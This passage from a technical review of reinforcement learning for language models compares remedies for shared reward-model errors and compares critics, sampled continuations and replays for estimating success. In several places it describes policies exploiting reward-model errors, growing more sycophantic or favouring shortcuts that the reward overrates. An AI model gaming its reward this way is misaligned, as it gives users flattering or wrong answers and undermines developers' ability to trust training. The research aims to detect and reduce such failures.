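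Shang and colleagues also proposed a new test of reward models that ignores some of the harmless errors. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and measured how well the test predicted which reward model would give the best results. It usually predicted this better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, but the correlations were below 0.4 and sometimes negative.

### Which remedies remove shared errors

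Averaging several reward models, like averaging other reference models, does not remove the errors they share. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that with n reward models, the effect of independent errors on the trained policy shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, but the effect of a shared bias remains.

In the best-of-100 example, averaging four reward models with independent errors cuts the error in the winner's score from 0.56 to 0.15. If the models share half of their error variance, the error is 0.36 with four models and can't fall below 0.30 however many models are averaged. Reward models that learned from the same raters, or started from the same language model, are likely to share errors.

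The KL penalty limits how far the policy can exploit the reward model's errors, but it doesn't correct them, and it also limits what the policy can learn from a correct reward. Ackermann and colleagues note that many developers have dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards.

Penalizing a known bias, such as length, does address a shared error, but it can make other errors worse. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted up to 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words). The policy's answers shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. This probably happened because hedging adds words and reward models already tend to score it lower. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a test with only those questions wouldn't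 have revealed the harm.

Testing on a fixed set of answers is not enough to tell whether a bias correction has worked. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four cases in which the reward, the correction and the test results are identical, even for a test that uses the true reward. The cases differ only in the starting model. After training, one policy has improved, another has improved but picked up a new bias, a third has only exchanged one bias for another, and the fourth has become worse. Developers therefore have to examine the trained policy's answers, including features they didn't try to change. None of the 30 published correction methods they reviewed came with all the evidence this would require.

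The usual tests of a correction for length can mislead. Lamparth and colleagues found that, when they pooled answers to all prompts, an older correction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 across five reward models. But among answers to the same prompt, which compete with each other, all four of the newer reward models ended up favoring shorter answers. In three of them, the correlation was stronger than it had been before the correction.

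Fein and colleagues instead edit the reward model's internal representation. They compare its internal activity on plain and hedged versions of the same answers, find the direction that separates the two, and remove it. This reduced the length and hedging biases without significantly lowering accuracy on a standard test. The method worked less well on sycophancy, perhaps because no single direction represents it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. Using it requires a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

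Ackermann and colleagues try to avoid unreliable scores without knowing how the scores are biased. Their method, gradient regularization, subtracts a multiple of the squared gradient of the expected reward, so it favors policies whose reward barely changes when the policy changes slightly. They argue that a narrow peak in the reward is likely to be an error, because small changes to an answer shouldn't greatly change its quality. In their experiments, the method worked better than a KL penalty and stopped a small model from exploiting the language model that judged its mathematics. But their theory doesn't rule out a policy settling in a flat region where the reward is wrong, which a general bias toward confident answers could easily create.

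Fresh human labels address the errors that come from extrapolation. Raters comparing answers from the current policy can reject a trick that the reward model has begun to reward, and the next reward model can learn from their choices. Collecting these labels is expensive, and they correct only the errors that raters notice. Raters who preferred answers that agreed with them in the first round will probably do so again.

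Changing who rates the answers, or how they rate them, is more promising for biases that come from the raters themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person is likely to share any mistake in the prompt. If so, independent raters would help, though the team hasn't tested this. Having raters check facts before choosing could also help with false claims, but it wouldn't help where the only standard is what people like.

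## Estimated chances of success in training reasoning models and agents

A mathematics problem has a definite answer, so a program can grade solutions without a reward model. But a model can still reach the correct answer by luck. Suppose a language model reasons for several pages without solving a problem, narrows the answer down to four candidates and picks one at random. A perfect checker marks a quarter of such guesses correct. Training then reinforces everything the model wrote in those attempts, including the inconclusive reasoning.

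This is outcome noise, and it averages out over enough attempts. If every answer in a large group is a guess of this kind, the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting that average gives a correct guess an advantage of 0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. Wrong guesses are three times as common, so the effects of right and wrong guesses on the shared reasoning cancel. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) reports that such averaging also works within answers. It estimates the value of individual tokens by comparing 256 continuations that start just after the token with 256 that start just before it. The gap in value between the tokens that training on outcomes made more likely and those it made less likely kept growing as training continued.

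But averaging takes many attempts, and each one uses computing time. A developer can remove much of the luck sooner by estimating the chance of success partway through an answer.

### Finishing the same reasoning several times

Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, measured how much correct answers depend on luck. They collected solutions to mathematics problems from two reasoning models, cut the reasoning at 90 percent of its length and had the same model finish it again. If the reasoning behind a correct answer had already settled it, nearly all the new endings should be correct too. For short, correct solutions to hard problems, only 74 percent of the new endings were correct. Many wrong answers also followed reasoning that often led to the right answer on another try.

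Both discrepancies were larger for shorter solutions. Developers often give extra reward to short correct answers to save computing time, so the extra reward may go to the answers that owe the most to luck.

Qian and colleagues then changed the reward. For each solution, the model wrote eight new endings, and their average correctness replaced the original grade. At a true success rate of 74 percent, a single grade has a standard deviation of 0.44 and an average of eight has one of 0.16. This is replacement with almost no bias, because the policy itself writes the endings and the usual checker grades them. (A limit on the length of the new endings could make the estimates slightly too low.)

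However, the new reward contains no information about the original ending, because the new endings don't depend on it. On average, the reward therefore neither encourages nor discourages what the model wrote after the cut. Qian and colleagues partly make up for this by replacing each solution that has a wrong answer but an above-average reward with one of the correct continuations.

The table shows average accuracy on three years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on two versions of a programming test. The high-compute version of GRPO used 128 answers per problem instead of 16.

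| Starting model and subject | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with 128 answers | Average of eight endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, mathematics | 89.3 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
| Qwen, mathematics | 87.8 | 90.3 | 88.3 | 91.4 |
| Nemotron, programming | 70.0 | 71.7 | 70.7 | 72.7 |
| Qwen, programming | 67.3 | 72.6 | 73.2 | 74.5 |

The new reward had the best average in all four rows, but the margins were modest. The three AIMEs have 90 problems in total, so a lead of three points amounts to fewer than three problems. For every method, Qian and colleagues reported the checkpoint that did best on these same tests, which inflates all the scores somewhat. On the newer programming test, one of the GRPO versions was ahead for each starting model.

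The position of the cut matters. Training made the Nemotron model worse when the cut kept a quarter of the reasoning or less, because the average over the endings then mostly measured how hard the problem was. When the cut kept 99 percent, the text often already contained the answer, and the average mathematics score fell to 91.4. With the cut at 90 percent, even two endings per solution gave an average of 92.9.

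### Critics as a cheaper estimate

Sampling is practical here because the endings are short. Eight endings, each a tenth of the original length, add about 80 percent to the amount of text. Grading every step this way would require far more sampling. For a 10,000-token solution, eight continuations from each of 20 evenly spaced points would take about 800,000 tokens, or 80 times the original.

A critic, also called a value function, is an alternative that takes less compute. It is usually a second language model that predicts the final reward from the prompt and the unfinished answer. It can estimate the chance of success at every token in a single pass, but it can repeat the same errors from one answer to the next.

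The crossover formula for outcomes and reference models also applies to critics and continuations. Where the policy succeeds half the time, a critic that is off by 0.20 is as accurate as the average outcome of about six continuations (0.25/0.04). A critic that is off by 0.05 is as accurate as the average of 100.

### Baseline or replacement

Training changes the probability of each token in proportion to its advantage. If R is the final reward and V(hₜ) is the critic's estimate from hₜ, the prompt and text before token t, a developer can use the critic as a baseline:

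Âₜ = R − V(hₜ).

An error in this baseline doesn't change the average update. Suppose the next token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. If the advantage is 1 in both cases, training pushes A's score up by 0.4 when the model chooses A and down by 0.6 when it chooses B. The average push is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0, so subtracting the same number from the reward in both cases has no effect on average. The baseline is a control variate, like the luck correction in poker, and a bad critic only makes the updates noisier.

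The baseline must not depend on which token the model chose. If token A earns 1 and token B earns 0, a baseline of 1 after A and 0 after B makes every advantage zero, and the model learns nothing. But the baseline can use information hidden from the policy. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) gave critics either the correct answer, a solved sudoku grid, or the policy's other attempts at the same problem. None of these depends on the next token of the attempt being evaluated, so the update is still correct on average. Training with these critics led to higher rewards than training with ordinary critics in all four comparisons.

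A developer can also replace the outcome with the critic's estimate. The advantage is then V(hₜ₊₁) − V(hₜ), the change in the estimate after one token. This removes the luck in the rest of the answer, but the critic's error at hₜ₊₁ depends on the chosen token, so that error no longer cancels.

Generalized advantage estimation, a method from 2015, covers both uses. It starts from the one-step differences

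δₜ = rₜ + γV(hₜ₊₁) − V(hₜ)

and adds them up with shrinking weights:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at token t, which is usually zero until the end, and γ is the discount factor, usually 1 for language models. When λ is 1, the intermediate estimates cancel and leave R − V(hₜ), so the critic is only a baseline. When λ is 0, only the one-step difference remains. Lowering λ from 1 toward 0 reduces noise but adds more of the critic's error.

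Suppose a model can take either a sound step, after which it succeeds 80 percent of the time, or a shortcut, after which it succeeds 60 percent of the time. The critic's estimate of the chance of success is 0.70 before this choice, 0.80 after the sound step, which is correct, and 0.90 after the shortcut, which is too high. One more step completes the answer.

| λ | Average advantage of the sound step | Average advantage of the shortcut |
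|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| 0.5 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| 1 | +0.10 | −0.10 |

Training favors the shortcut whenever λ is below one third.

In long answers, λ has to be extremely close to 1 for the outcome to matter. With a λ of 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away has a weight of 0.6 percent. Venkatraman and colleagues tried 0.999888, which leaves the final reward 40 percent of its weight after 8,192 tokens. On a mixture of reasoning puzzles, this gave clearly higher rewards than a λ of 1, although they ran each setting only twice. The reduction in noise apparently outweighed the small amount of bias from the critic. They note that earlier studies compared 1 with much smaller values, and so could easily have missed this.

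### How accurate critics are

Researchers can test a critic by comparing its estimates with the success rates of sampled continuations. Ordinary critics have done poorly at tracking how the chance of success changes within an answer.

*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model takes a correct step and then wrongly claims that x = 0 is the only solution. The success rate of continuations fell by 0.992, but the critic's estimate rose by 0.036. Across many answers, the critic did about as well as guessing, getting the direction of such changes right 50.34 percent of the time early in training and 45.91 percent at the end.

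In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that critics' estimates stay fairly flat where true success rates jump. They trace this partly to the training target, since the critic has to predict the same final reward R at every token. For an answer with T tokens, estimates vₜ and average estimate v̄, the squared error is

(1/T) Σ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (vₜ − v̄)².

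The right-hand term penalizes any variation within the answer. This penalty can't be the whole explanation, because with unlimited data the true success rates would still minimize the average error. Neighboring tokens also produce nearly identical training signals, so the critic's training data is less varied than the number of tokens suggests. When Li and colleagues trained the critic on only three widely spaced points per answer, its squared error fell by 36, 11 and 21 percent at 30, 60 and 90 percent of the way through the answer.

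Larger critics don't seem to solve the problem. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, ten times at each size, to predict the success of one fixed policy. Errors were similar at every size but varied sharply between runs. Shan and colleagues argue that judging an unfinished solution can take more computation than a single pass through the model allows. Their critic writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10, and its accuracy improved more with size than that of the other critics.

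Critics are better at telling promising attempts from hopeless ones. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) tested an ordinary critic on agents that handle customer requests with tools. The critic's estimates explained 41 percent of the variance in outcomes for retail tasks, which it had trained on, and 28 percent for airline tasks, which it had not. Li and colleagues also found that critics' estimates differ between answers even when they are flat within each one.

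### Critics and continuations in training

A critic can be a useful baseline even when it predicts rewards poorly. In the stock-forecasting study by Guo and colleagues, the critic explained only 8 percent of the variance in rewards in the first third of an investigation, 21 percent in the middle third and 37 percent in the last. Training with it raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 40.7 to 47.0. The same method without a critic reached 42.0, and GRPO reached 41.4.

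Small improvements in a critic can also come with large gains in the policy. Wang and colleagues built a critic that adds up changes in log-odds at each token instead of making a new estimate at every point. With the policy held fixed, this raised the share of correctly predicted directions only from 50.7 to 52.7 percent. Yet policies trained with the new critic scored 7.0 and 8.4 points higher in mathematics than those trained with the standard one. Better tracking within answers may therefore explain only part of these gains.

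A bad critic can be worse than no critic. On sudoku, Venkatraman and colleagues got lower rewards with an ordinary critic as the baseline than with the group's average reward. They reduced this shortfall by mixing the two baselines, weighting them by how well each had predicted rewards in earlier batches. Basing the weight on the current batch would have been the mistake that Kim and Sandholm warn against in poker.

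Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, compared sampled estimates with a blend of samples and a critic. If the critic's estimate is V and n continuations have an average value of G, their estimate is

(κV + nG)/(κ + n),

where κ is the number of continuations the critic counts for. They set it to 1. The comparison method VinePPO uses continuations alone. All methods could generate the same amount of text at each training step.

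| Test | GRPO | Continuations alone | Critic and continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-style research, 9 billion parameters | 48.2 | 46.6 | 55.4 |
| Legal and policy rules, 9 billion parameters | 52.4 | 49.4 | 56.5 |
| Legal and policy rules, 27 billion parameters | 74.3 | 74.9 | 76.3 |

For the smaller model, continuations alone did worse than GRPO, which doesn't estimate intermediate chances. Their lack of bias didn't make up for the amount of text they used. The 90 percent confidence interval for the blend's lead over GRPO is 2.4 to 12.1 points on the research test and 0.6 to 7.7 on the rules test. For the larger model, the interval includes zero.

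Much of the gain seems to come from choosing where to sample. FOCUS adds continuations where the predicted reduction in error is largest. When Jiang and colleagues chose the points at random instead, the score on the rules test fell from 56.5 to 52.7, about the same as GRPO's. This may be because the formula gives a single continuation as much weight as the critic. Where the chance of success is one half, one continuation reduces the expected squared error only if the critic is off by more than 0.29, and increases it if the critic is off by less.

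### Replaying a random sample of steps

A blend keeps part of the critic's error. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a few replays to correct a model's predictions without bias. Its agents answer questions by searching, reading passages and checking claims. An answer scores 1 if both it and its list of supporting evidence are right, and 0 otherwise.

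To measure a step's value, they restore the agent's tools to their state just before the step. They run the step the agent took and an alternative, then let the same policy finish both attempts. The difference D between the two final scores is a noisy measurement of the step's value, Δ. They choose the alternative without looking at the step taken, so using it as a baseline adds no bias.

Replaying every step would be too expensive. A predictor therefore gives each step an estimated value d, and the program replays the step with a known probability q. If S is 1 for a replayed step and 0 otherwise, the corrected value is

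Δ̂ = d + (S/q)(D − d).

Suppose a step is worth 0.20, the predictor estimates 0.30, and q is 0.10. Nine times out of ten there is no replay, and the value stays at 0.30. When there is a replay, the corrected value averages 0.30 + (0.20 − 0.30)/0.10 = −0.70. The overall average is 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × (−0.70) = 0.20, the step's true value. The average is correct for any prediction because S/q averages 1 and the draw is independent of the replay's result. As in poker, the predictor must be fixed before the replays begin.

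The price is noise. Meng and colleagues give the variance as

Var(D)/q + (1/q − 1)(d − Δ)².

Using replays alone is the same as setting d to zero, so the predictions help exactly when d is closer to the true value than zero is. In the example, the predictions help because 0.30 is off by 0.10, while zero is off by 0.20.

But the improvement can be small. If the policy succeeds 60 percent of the time after the step and 40 percent of the time after the alternative, and the two results are independent, D has a variance of 0.48. The corrected value has a variance of 4.89, compared with 5.16 for replays alone. Even a perfect predictor would lower it only to 4.80. If the prediction were 0.10 too high on every such step, the average corrected value would become more accurate than the average prediction only after about 489 steps.

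The noise was also large in actual training. The corrected values had a variance of 1.90, compared with 0.027 for the predictions. One percent of the steps accounted for 26 percent of the total weight in the updates.

### A misreported probability

The correction has to use the probability with which the program actually chose each step. If it divides by q̄ instead of q, the bias is

(1 − q/q̄)(d − Δ).

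In the example, recording 0.20 instead of 0.10 gives an average of 0.25, and recording 0.05 gives 0.10. A developer who divides by a larger number to limit large corrections is making the same mistake on purpose. Meng and colleagues instead set a minimum replay probability of 0.05 when choosing the steps, which limits the corrections without introducing bias.

The bias is the product of the errors in the prediction and the probability, so it disappears if either one is right. Statisticians call such estimators doubly robust. The correction for intensive-care policies has a similar property, but here the program sets the probabilities itself.

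### What the correction gained

Meng and colleagues tested the correction on an artificial task where they could calculate the exact values. Averaged over 256 repetitions, the corrected values had a typical error of 0.067, compared with 0.116 for the predictor alone. With only one repetition, which is all a single training update uses, the correction again did better than the predictor alone, but a biased version that apparently used replay results without reweighting them came closest to the right update.

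In training, the unbiased version did best. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several linked facts, agents trained with it got both the answer and the evidence right 36.8 percent of the time, compared with 34.5 percent with the predictor alone, 35.0 percent with replays alone and 35.1 percent with the biased version. Ordinary training without replays reached 31.0 percent with the same amount of generated text, though it used about 12 percent less computation.

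The gains built up slowly. After one update from the same starting point, the method with the correction scored 0.36 points higher on MuSiQue than one that used the same replays without it, and 0.12 points higher on another question set, HotpotQA, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. With the most computation tested on MuSiQue, replaying steps chosen uniformly at random scored 39.5 percent and the paper's more selective method scored 36.8 percent, but results varied by more than three points between runs.

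### One policy and one checker

Even an unbiased estimate measures only how often the current policy will reach an answer that the checker accepts. Suppose a model can try to solve a problem with a general method or by trying cases. The general method works 20 percent of the time, because the model makes algebra mistakes, and trying cases works 60 percent of the time. Training will favor trying cases, even if the general method would be better for a model with more reliable algebra.

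A critic's estimates also have to account for these weaknesses. Shan and colleagues found that GPT-5 estimated success rates poorly when it had too little information about the policy. How often an 8-billion-parameter model will finish a partial solution depends on more than whether that solution is sound. They therefore give their critic the policy's size and recent average success rate. Meng and colleagues use the latest version of the policy for each new batch of replays, since the value of a step changes as the policy learns.

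Sampled continuations can reveal a lucky guess, because the luck usually doesn't repeat, but they can't reveal flawed reasoning that reliably leads to the right answer, because nearly all the continuations will still reach that answer. The checker's mistakes also carry over into the estimate. If the checker accepts a certain wrong answer and all eight continuations reach it, the estimated success rate will be 100 percent.

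Meng and colleagues simulated a bad checker by reversing 20 percent of its verdicts during training, mostly so that it accepted wrong results. Their method's score on MuSiQue fell from 36.8 to 30.2 percent. Its lead over a method with the same access to replays but no statistical correction shrank from 3.9 points to 0.1.
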